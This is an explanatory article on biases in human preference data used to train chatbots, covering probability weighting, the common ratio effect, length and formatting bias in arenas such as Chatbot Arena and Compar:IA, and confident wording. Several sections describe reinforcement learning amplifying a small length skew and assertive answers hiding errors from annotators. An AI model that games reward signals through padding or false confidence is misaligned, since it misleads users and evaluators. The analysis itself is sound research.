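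The second problem is the same as the first, except that all the probabilities are divided by four. Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Dividing the probabilities by four divides both options' totals by four, so the preference shouldn't change. The shift from the safer option to the riskier one is called the common ratio effect.

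Probability weighting can explain this reversal. With an exponent of 0.61, an 80% chance of $4,000 feels like $2,680, which is less than the certain $3,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, the 25% chance of $3,000 feels like $885 and the 20% chance of $4,000 feels like $1,051. The order changes because going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by a third, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only a ninth.

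Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that the effect depends on how people respond. The most common choices followed the pattern above, but when people rated how happy the same options would make them, the most common ratings favoured the safer option in both problems. Ratings were therefore more consistent than choices, the reverse of the result for the fourfold pattern.

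### Ranking twenty options instead of two

If choosing within a pair causes part of the effect, ranking a larger set might remove that part. Bateman, Day and colleagues tested this in three experiments, reported in *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*.

In the first study, about 150 people made pairwise choices and ranked two sets of twenty options. Each set contained ten gambles and ten sure amounts, each on its own strip of card. People arranged the strips from best to worst, without ties. Both tasks had real stakes. In the ranking task, the researchers could draw two strips at random and let the participant play whichever they had ranked higher.

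Four tests compared people's preferences between a sure amount and a gamble with their preferences when the odds of both were cut to a fifth or a quarter. The table counts people whose two preferences were inconsistent. "Usual" means they switched from the safer option to the riskier one when the odds fell, and "opposite" means they switched the other way.

| Original pair | Reduced odds | Choice: usual / opposite | Ranking: usual / opposite |
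|---|---|---|---|
| Sure £9 or 50% chance of £25 | 20% or 10% | 39 / 9 | 30 / 23 |
| Sure £9 or 75% chance of £15 | 20% or 15% | 55 / 10 | 29 / 27 |
| Sure £6 or 60% chance of £15 | 25% or 15% | 30 / 17 | 22 / 31 |
| Sure £6 or 80% chance of £9 | 25% or 20% | 62 / 13 | 27 / 37 |

The common ratio effect was statistically significant in all four tests with choices and in none with rankings. Yet people were inconsistent about as often under both methods, in 235 cases with choices and 226 with rankings. The errors under ranking no longer leaned in one direction, which made them closer to noise.

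Most of the change came from the pairs with reduced odds. For example, 44 people chose a 15% chance of £15 over a 20% chance of £9 but ranked the £9 option higher, while only 8 did the reverse.

The second experiment used new gambles and sets of 25 options. With choices, the effect was strong in all three tests. With rankings, it remained significant in only one, which had about 27 inconsistencies in the usual direction and 12 in the opposite direction.

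In the third experiment, 100 people faced a wider range of gambles, and more of the common ratio effect survived ranking. The effect was significant in 8 of 12 tests with choices and in 5 of 12 with rankings. In one test, ranking produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Full rankings therefore weaken the effect considerably but don't reliably eliminate it.

### Why ranking changes the answer

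Bateman and colleagues favour an explanation from similarity theory, which the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Jonathan Leland developed. When two gambles differ clearly in both odds and prizes, people weigh the odds against the prizes. When the odds look nearly the same, people largely ignore them and choose the bigger prize. A sure £9 and a 75% chance of £15 differ clearly in both. Dividing the odds by five gives 20% and 15%, which many people treat as roughly equal, so they choose the gamble with the £15 prize.

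On this account, the effect should be strongest when the reduced odds are closest together, and it was. In the first experiment, 79% of the people who chose the safer option at the original odds switched when the reduced odds differed by 5 percentage points, and 64% switched when the reduced odds differed by 10.

Similarity theory also predicts that people will choose in circles. Suppose someone is offered a 25% chance of £6, a 20% chance of £9 and a 15% chance of £15. They might prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, because each step lowers the probability by only five points. But they may notice the ten-point gap between the first and the third, and prefer the first. In the first experiment, 17 people chose in this circle and 5 in the opposite one. In the second experiment, each of four such sets of three gambles produced 18 to 20 circles in the predicted direction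 and at most 4 in the other.

A full ranking can't contain a cycle, so a person whose pairwise choices form one (A over B, B over C, C over A) has to reverse at least one of them. The larger set of gambles also covers nearly the full range of odds, which may encourage people to judge each gamble as a whole. So if developers split a ranking into pairs, some of the labels may differ from what the same annotator would have chosen in a direct comparison.

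Another departure from expected utility survived ranking. Suppose someone can have a sure £10, a gamble with a 30% chance of £20 and a 50% chance of £10, or a mixture, where a coin flip decides which of those two they get. Under expected utility, the mixture should never be the best or the worst of the three, because its expected utility is the average of the other two. When people made choices, 20 of those who didn't choose in circles put the mixture first and 18 put it last. When people ranked the options, 25 put it first and 8 put it last. Across six such tests, people significantly favoured the mixture in four with choices and in all six with rankings.

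Probability weighting can produce this preference. With an exponent of 0.61 and no other distortion, the sure £10 is worth 10, the gamble 9.96 and the mixture 10.04. The differences are tiny, but they show how a weighting distortion could survive ranking when a similarity shortcut doesn't. Both may affect pairwise choices together. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) varied how the payoffs of two gambles lined up, and found that both weighting and the makeup of the pair influenced choices.

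### Reconciling the two results

Direct choice removed the fourfold pattern found in prices, while ranking weakened a common ratio effect found in direct choice. Both results make sense if people use different shortcuts when they price, choose and rank. They seem contradictory only if a single weighting function governs every answer.

Harbaugh and colleagues always compared a gamble with a sure amount. The odds of the two options are usually quite different, so people have little reason to ignore them, and they don't have to invent a price. Bateman and colleagues produced the common ratio effect using pairs that included two risky gambles with similar odds, where people are most tempted to ignore the odds because they are similar. The two studies also measured different things. Harbaugh and colleagues compared each gamble with its average payout, while Bateman and colleagues checked whether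 two choices were consistent.

Order-based feedback seems to remove the part of apparent probability weighting that comes from the difficulty of naming a number. Whether it also removes the common ratio effect depends on whether people see two options or many. Bateman and colleagues argue that, at least for gambles, pairwise choices may be more vulnerable to bias than rankings of large sets, which economists had often assumed were less reliable because they require more thought.

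### Noise as another explanation

Random errors can produce something like the common ratio effect in a person who doesn't weight probabilities. Suppose a sure amount is worth 3 to someone and a gamble is worth 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the sure amount 73% of the time. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four reduces the values to 0.75 and 0.5, and they then choose the safer option 56% of the time. If the errors in the two choices are independent, this person switches from the safer option to the riskier one, as in the common ratio effect, 32% of the time and switches the other way 15% of the time, although the safer option is always worth more to them.

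McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) by asking 900 participants for valuations instead of choices. Each participant stated the sure amount that was as good as a gamble, then the amount that would make the two equally good after the odds of both were reduced. Under expected utility, the two amounts should match. The researchers found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect suggests.

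Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the valuations also have problems. For example, comparing average valuations gives a biased test unless people are exactly risk-neutral. They also point out that the effect of noise on choices depends on where the noise enters. If a person's taste for each prize varies from moment to moment, reducing the odds doesn't change how often they choose the safer option. If the error is instead added to the total value of each gamble, as in the Bradley-Terry model, reducing the odds moves choices towards an even split.

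Neither kind of noise should turn a majority for the safer option into a majority for the riskier one, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid count the common ratio effect only when the majority switches. They applied this stricter test to 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann had collected from 39 articles for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). The effect appeared in 41% of the designs and its opposite in 7%. In the 2024 experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures were 10%.

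Noise also does not easily explain the choices in *Ranking Versus Choice*. In its first experiment, 56% of people preferred a 75% chance of £15 to a sure £9. When the chances of winning were cut to a fifth of their original values, noise should have pulled this share towards 50%, but it rose to 85%.

Further evidence comes from *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, in which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each of 18 choices between two gambles 11 times, and timed every choice. People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. The researchers inferred that a student preferred an option only if, for every time cutoff, the student had chosen it at least as often as the other option within that time. This method avoids assuming a particular formula for the errors in students' choices.

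The test identified a preference in about 90% of cases. For one set of gambles, 61% of students with identifiable preferences favoured the riskier option when both options were uncertain, but only 9% did when the safer option was certain. The other two sets gave similar results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that noise could explain much of the older evidence, but it can't explain their own results.

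The two sides now disagree less. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 2,102 people with 20 combinations of odds, again relying mainly on valuations. This time they found a modest common ratio preference, which grew as they reduced the odds more sharply and disappeared when the reduction was mild. Participants also strongly liked mixtures like the coin flip above. Most leading models, under their usual assumptions, predict that people will dislike such mixtures or be neutral to them, so even a real common ratio effect doesn't establish that the weighting function is right.

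Even people who weight probabilities may rarely rank two options wrongly. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person with moderate weighting who faced 3,645 combinations of odds and prizes. Reducing the odds reversed the person's preference in only 10.5% of them, and in all of these cases the average payout of the original gamble was within about 20% of the sure amount. The simulation included only gains, and a rare disaster allows larger errors. In the earlier example, a system with a mean value of 9.4 would rank below any sure value above 5.5.

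### Learning from people who weight probabilities

A learner trained on people's choices can mistake probability weighting for strong feelings about outcomes. Suppose it assumes that people compare mean values, but they rate the risky system as good as a sure 5.5. The learner must then infer that the dangerous answer is worth about −444 instead of −50. It would therefore prefer a system that is always worth 6 to the risky one, whose true mean is 9.4.

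*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this mistake with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. The researchers simulated every action 50 times, because pedestrians might react differently each time, and recorded features such as progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared actions by their distributions of outcomes.

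Some simulated users followed expected utility, while others followed prospect theory with Prelec's weighting function. The researchers trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that also estimated how users treated gains, losses and probabilities. They measured each learner's regret, the value lost when it chose a different action than the user would have chosen.

With the risk-sensitive users, the learner that modelled their risk sensitivity steadily reduced its regret as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's regret stayed higher. The simpler learner did better with users who followed expected utility, because it had less to estimate.

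The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers built the distortion into them. The experiment also doesn't isolate probability weighting. One group of users counted losses 2.25 times as much as gains, and the other counted them three times as much, so loss aversion may account for part of the difference.

The benchmark also counts a learner as successful when it reproduces the user's caution. This is reasonable if the caution is a real preference, but not if it is a mistake the user would want to correct. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of telling the two apart, including asking people how confident they were in their choices. The methods gave different answers about which risky choices people could improve.

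A robot or chatbot has less reason to copy people's caution, because it takes the same kind of gamble thousands of times and its average result will be close to the mean. People only partly adjust for repetition. In seven studies with 2,391 participants, DeKay, Schley and colleagues found that common-ratio effects shrank but didn't disappear when a gamble would be played many times (*The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*).

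### Do annotators of text face probabilities?

Someone who compares two chatbot answers usually sees two finished texts and no probabilities, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues left the weighting function out of KTO. Weighting could still matter when the answers themselves discuss risk. If one answer recommends surgery with a 1% risk of death and another recommends a safer treatment that helps less, an annotator may reject the surgery because 1% feels like 8%. Comparing the answers directly wouldn't prevent this, because the annotator still has to weigh the risk of death against the greater benefit of surgery.

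In most other cases, the annotator judges single outputs and the training algorithm averages the rewards. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, that answer gets a weight of 1% in the average, however the annotator would have weighed the risk. The penalty is more likely to be the wrong size, since near-unanimous choices don't measure how large a gap is. If the reward model scores the dangerous answer 5 below a good one instead of 60 below, a system whose good answers score 10 has an average reward of 9.95, even if its rare failures are catastrophic.

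Annotators face something like a gamble when they try two chatbots and then say which is better. But they learn the risks from experience instead of reading them, and this often leads people to give rare events too little weight instead of too much. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004), students chose between options such as a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 32. Some students read the odds. Others drew as many sample outcomes as they liked before making the choice that counted.

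Among students who read the odds, 48% chose a 10% chance of 32 points, compared with 20% of those who learned about the gamble by sampling its outcomes. For an 80% chance of 4 points, where the rarer outcome was winning nothing, the shares were 36% and 88%. In both cases, the students who sampled acted as if the rarer outcome mattered less than it did to those who read the odds.

The main reason is that people take small samples. The median student drew 15 outcomes in total, and a rare event often doesn't occur in so few draws. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices and also identified small samples as the largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds.

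The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, 82% of annotators who try it 20 times will never see a failure. Suppose its other answers are worth 10 and each failure is worth −200, for a mean of 7.9. An alternative that is always worth 9 would be better, but those 82% would prefer the chatbot that sometimes fails. With a thousand annotators, the majority would still prefer the worse chatbot, even though their 20,000 conversations with it would contain about 200 failures. Annotators would record those failures if they judged each conversation instead of giving one overall verdict at the end.

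## Length and formatting

Annotators of text rarely see a probability, but they always see an answer's length and any headings, lists and bold text. A preference for these features survives ranking because they belong to the answer, like the length cue in the earlier worked example. It affects every comparison between answers that differ in them. Ranking a full set of answers doesn't remove the bias, because the longest of nine answers benefits from its length in all eight of its pairs.

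### How often the longer answer wins

Longer answers win most of the time in some data. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes left after excluding ties and pairs of equal length. It won 57% of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

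Some of those voters had good reason to prefer the longer answer. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer was only 61 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 21% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. Many of these answers probably left out something the user needed.

The effect can also be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of about 169,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Even when the averages are this close, there can be a clear tendency to choose the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the same data in which the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs.

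Length made little difference in a small test in Icelandic. *SAGA* (2026) compared text from a specially trained language model with text from its base model. Native speakers preferred the trained model's text in 78% of decisive judgments when it was longer and in 77% when it wasn't. In Danish, the preference was if anything stronger without the extra length, at 76% compared with 66%. But the figures for text that wasn't longer come from only 19 Icelandic pairs and 14 Danish pairs.

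People's preference for length also varies with the language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, it was strongest in Hindi, where people picked the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. On average, AI judges favoured longer answers by 4.7 percentage points more than people did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, but two smaller models favoured length slightly less than people did. Replacing human annotators with a model can therefore increase this bias.

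### Adjusting a ranking for style

Public arenas, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, try to remove the effects of style statistically. LMSYS introduced the method for its Chatbot Arena in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The usual ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry regression. Each chatbot gets one number for its strength, and the regression finds the strengths that best predict all the votes. To control for style, LMSYS added the style difference between the two answers to the formula:

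$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + g \cdot d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two chatbots, *d* is how much longer A's answer is, and *g* is the style coefficient, which measures how strongly length predicts the vote. The regression can estimate *g* together with all the strengths because a chatbot writes more than its opponent in some contests and less in others. If chatbots tend to do better in the contests where they write more, *g* is positive.

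LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore a 2% difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a 33% difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then divided these values by their standard deviation. It did the same for the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text, so a *d* of 1 is roughly the size of a typical difference for every feature.

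LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, which means that making an answer one standard deviation longer raises its odds of winning by 28%. In an otherwise even contest, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, they rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because formatting was then a proxy for length.

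Suppose one chatbot beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a gap in strength of 0.41. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer, length accounts for 0.25 of that gap. With the remaining gap of 0.16, it would win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length.

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place down to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th down to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. LMSYS at first offered the adjusted ranking as an alternative view. According to Huang and colleagues, it has been the default on the site, now called Arena, since May 2025. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to the emotional tone of answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

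### The French votes

The most detailed study of style in an arena uses data from Compar:IA, which the French government runs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and ranked 116 chatbots. They reconstructed the text each user could see when voting and excluded anything the chatbots wrote later.

The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer one standard deviation ahead on a feature. All the estimates account for which chatbots wrote the answers.

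| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for any single vote. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 54%, and an 8.3% increase raises it to 52%.

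Most of the estimates shrink as more features enter the regression, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and have headings and lists. The regression divides the effect among features that usually appear together, so none of these figures is the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer. Vocabulary variety, the share of different words within a 50-word window, is easier to separate because it is almost unrelated to length. But a varied vocabulary may just be a sign of more specific content.

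Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among answers above the median.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one question and by 3.1% when they voted after two or more. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they know more about the chatbots. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

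Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted rankings were better by comparing them with seven measures of capability that don't depend on people's votes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and covered 38 of the chatbots. Its rank correlation with the Compar:IA ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the match on all seven measures, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The full adjustment improved the match on only one measure, which covered ten chatbots.

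These comparisons don't show which ranking is best, partly because they leave out some of the chatbots that moved most. On the live site in July 2026, style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, but the Epoch index had no matching entry for it. Many of the tests also measure skills such as advanced mathematics and coding, while arena users may care more about a clear explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

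### Why the coefficients differ between arenas

Huang and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment as LMSYS to two rounds of voting. Before the second round, the AI agents trained their chatbots further, using the votes from the first. The table compares the style coefficients with those that LMSYS published in 2024.

| Feature | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
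|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headings | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

The coefficients for single features vary a lot between rounds. Bold text seems important in the first round and irrelevant in the second, while the coefficient for length more than doubles. The estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance could explain much of this variation. The first-round data are also compatible with length having no effect.

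The combined effect was more stable. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win an otherwise even contest 66% of the time in the first round and 67% in the second, compared with 58% in Chatbot Arena. Voters in both rounds seem to have favoured long, heavily formatted answers to a similar degree, even though the weights of the individual features in the regression differed between rounds.

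The adjustment can change which chatbot looks best. In the first round, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161. After the adjustment, they were nearly level at 1,094 and 1,095. In a targeted set of 65 second-round contests between the two, voters clearly preferred NVIDIA's chatbot, which won 39 and lost 18. The adjusted rating estimates what would happen if the answers had the same style, but the voters were comparing answers with different styles.

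### Clinicians' preferences and safety

Expert annotators also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of medical answers without knowing which of 13 language models had written each one. The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones.

The most preferred models weren't always the safest. The top-ranked model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second and 5.0% for the third. Some of these differences may reflect how hard the cases were, because the models didn't all face the same ones.

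Elhassan and colleagues describe the link between preference and safety as negative, but their results are mixed. For short answers, a model's preference score correlated with accuracy at 0.62 and with harmlessness at 0.25. For long answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. With so few models, −0.14 is hard to distinguish from zero. More striking, preference tracked accuracy fairly well for short answers but not for long ones.

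In individual comparisons, clinicians rarely chose an answer that they scored as less accurate or more harmful than the alternative. Among about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, they rated the answer they chose as more accurate 61% of the time, equally accurate 37% of the time and less accurate 2% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 54%, 42% and 4%. Some of this agreement may arise because the same clinician both voted and scored the answers, and may have wanted the two to match.

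Because there are many ties, other features can decide the vote. A combination of length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer. The result doesn't show how much length mattered by itself.

### Is length a bias or part of quality?

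A longer answer often deserves to win. It may cover an exception that the shorter one misses, or show the steps of a calculation so that the user can check them. LMSYS cites step-by-step reasoning as one thing that can make an answer both longer and better. Headings can help readers find what they need.

Some of the French results fit this view. Extra length mattered most when answers were short, as expected if people value completeness. Code blocks were linked to winning when users asked for code and to losing when they asked for help with writing. Voters with a general taste for visible formatting would have favored code blocks in both cases.

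Other evidence suggests that people give length too much credit. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers comparing legal work chose the excellent output much less often when the weaker one was longer. In the clinical data, long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% compared with 24%). The long answers may have dealt with harder cases, though, since failures were also more common when the case description was long.

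Longer answers can win partly because of bias and partly because they are better. Suppose a chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and this raises its measured strength by 0.25, of which 0.15 reflects useful content and 0.10 is bias. The raw ranking overrates the chatbot by 0.10, but an adjustment that removes the full 0.25 underrates it by 0.15, which is a larger error.

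Collecting more votes can't show how much of the 0.25 comes from voters liking the extra words and how much from their liking the extra information in them, because the regression gives the same coefficient in either case. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers can't separate the two either.

### Experiments that separate length from quality

The most direct test is to change the length or formatting of an answer while keeping its content fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges this way, pairing 50 answers with longer versions that added elaboration but no new facts. It also paired complete answers with shortened versions. A judge that chooses only by length would pick the longer answer in both tests, while one that chooses by quality would pick the complete answer over the shortened one but wouldn't favour the padding. Claude came closest to the second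 pattern, slightly preferring the answers without padding and picking the complete answer 96% of the time.

Padding can make an answer worse by wasting the reader's time. Judges who show no preference between the original and the padded version may therefore still be biased toward length, just enough to offset this harm. Changes in formatting are easier to interpret because a researcher can remove bold text without changing the words. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of identical content.

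Telling a chatbot to write more is a weaker test, because the content changes too. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detailed answers and had GPT-4-Turbo judge them. Llama's score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. The advantage disappeared after style control, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the normal one 41.7. But the extra detail may have been useful, in which case the adjustment removed some credit for real quality.

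Style control may overcorrect. When Li and colleagues told the same chatbot to use more formatting, its raw score barely changed, from 44.5 to 44.9, but its adjusted score was 34.9, almost seven points below the normal version's. Either the instruction made the content worse, or the adjustment subtracted much more than the formatting had added.

Researchers can also compare answers of matched length, so that length can't explain which answer wins, although pairs that happen to match may differ from other pairs. The Icelandic and Danish tests come close to this design, because they include a separate analysis of pairs in which the favoured text wasn't longer.

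Reversing the lengths, as in the lawyers' experiment, shows whether something about the longer version attracts votes. But if the rewrite also adds useful content, the experiment can't separate a bias toward length from a preference for better content. A stronger experiment would combine the two methods by writing a short and a long version of each answer, both containing the same facts, and comparing every version of one answer with every version of the other.

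### How training amplifies a small skew

By 2023, researchers had found that reward models often give higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality. Many early remedies treated the relationship between reward and length as a straight line, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount for each extra word. Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained a small model to predict the reward from length alone and found that the reward rose steeply for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. Similarly, in the French votes, extra length mattered mostly for short answers.

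Length is an easy pattern for a reward model to learn. In the data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues used, a model that always picked the longer answer would be right 58% of the time, but wrong in every pair where people chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, so the pairs where people chose the longer answer need to be tested separately from those where they chose the shorter one.

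Reinforcement learning can turn this modest tendency into a strong habit. Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a long answer of equal quality, and at first it gives each half the time. If people choose the long answer in 58% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 0.32 in reward. Training then multiplies the odds of a long answer by

$$e^{0.32/0.1} \approx 25$$

if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1. In the ideal case, the chatbot ends up giving the long answer about 96% of the time, although people preferred it only slightly. A stronger penalty weakens the effect. At a strength of 1, the share of long answers would rise only to 58%.

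The same calculation applies whether people choose the long answer because it contains more or because it looks more thorough. Even when extra length is useful on average, training can make the chatbot answer simple questions at length, unless the reward model has learned when a short answer is enough.

Length biases persist in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found them in every reward model it tested, including some that scored short wrong answers above correct ones because their developers had overcorrected for the bias toward long answers.

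Training on votes doesn't always make answers longer. In the second round of RSI Arena, half of the ten chatbots wrote longer answers. One of them went from a median of 61 tokens to 508 and improved more than any other chatbot, even after adjustment for style. Another gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The best agent-trained chatbot cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and remained level with NVIDIA's chatbot in the adjusted ranking.

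## Confident wording and flattery

The bias toward confident wording survives ranking whenever two answers differ in how confident they sound, because tone, like length, is a property of the answer. Annotators may prefer a confident answer even when they see all its errors, or the tone may keep them from noticing the errors. Annotators who try to ignore style can resist the first effect but not the second, because they can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

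Trying to reward accuracy can create a bias towards confident answers. Suppose an annotator has no preference for either tone, but notices half of the errors in cautious answers and only a tenth of those in assertive ones. If the annotator compares a cautious answer with an assertive one and each contains one error, they will notice only the cautious answer's error 45% of the time and only the assertive answer's 5% of the time. In the other half of comparisons, the two look equally accurate and the annotator picks at random. The assertive answer therefore wins 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the annotator ignored accuracy.

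Liking an assertive tone makes hidden errors more harmful. If the assertive answer has an error and the cautious one has none, this annotator notices the error 10% of the time and otherwise sees a tie. Breaking ties at random would give the assertive answer 45% of the votes, but breaking them by even a slight preference for its tone would give it 90%.

### When confidence is a useful sign

Trusting confident people is often reasonable. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the "confidence heuristic", assumed that people sound more confident when they know more, and that listeners therefore treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic works well when two friends are choosing a restaurant, because both want a good meal, but badly with a used-car dealer, who gains from sounding confident about any car.

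*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with pairs of people who had to pick the same suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and they could talk but not show each other their likenesses. As the heuristic predicts, good evidence made people more confident, and their confidence helped persuade their partners. A later experiment with geometric shapes found similar effects face to face and through instant messages, so words alone seem to be enough to produce them.

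The heuristic of trusting confident speakers fails if their tone doesn't match what they know. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine chatbots from 2023 four-option multiple-choice questions. The chatbots were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed doubt. Guessing would give 25%. Their tone carried some information, but much less than a phrase like "I'm certain" implies.

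People can learn how far to trust a tone if they find out which answers were correct, but annotators usually don't find out. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, players saw whether each answer was correct. When the chatbot's tone matched its accuracy, players knew almost perfectly when to rely on it after about 20 questions.

### Errors that an assertive tone hides

The main evidence that tone hides errors comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

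The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help.

| Style | According to crowd workers | According to the careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three styles in exactly the opposite order from the careful check. Even if all their marks were right, they caught only about one in eleven errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious answers.

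The careful check covered only about 60 answers per style, so chance could explain the difference in true error rates, though it is less likely to explain the difference in how many errors the crowd workers missed. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This makes it more surprising that crowd workers found more errors in them.

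A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and a third group rated how assertive they were. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. The quality raters may have favored assertive answers, but good answers may also sound more assertive.

The two ways tone can sway people may be hard to separate, because disliking an answer can make people see errors in it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. The workers marked factual errors in these answers more often, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts any less true. An answer that makes a good first impression may similarly get less scrutiny.

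All of these judgments were error marks and ratings. The crowd workers saw two answers at a time but judged each one separately, so the study doesn't show how often they would have chosen the assertive answer in a pairwise comparison. An error they missed still wouldn't affect their choice, unless seeing the two answers contradict each other prompted them to check.

### A penalty for doubt

Preference data suggest that liking confidence and disliking doubt are different biases. Zhou and colleagues looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of certainty were slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), and expressions of doubt were also less common (4.47% compared with 5.02%). When the researchers compared texts in pairs, plain statements beat texts that expressed either certainty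 or doubt, and texts that expressed certainty beat those that expressed doubt.

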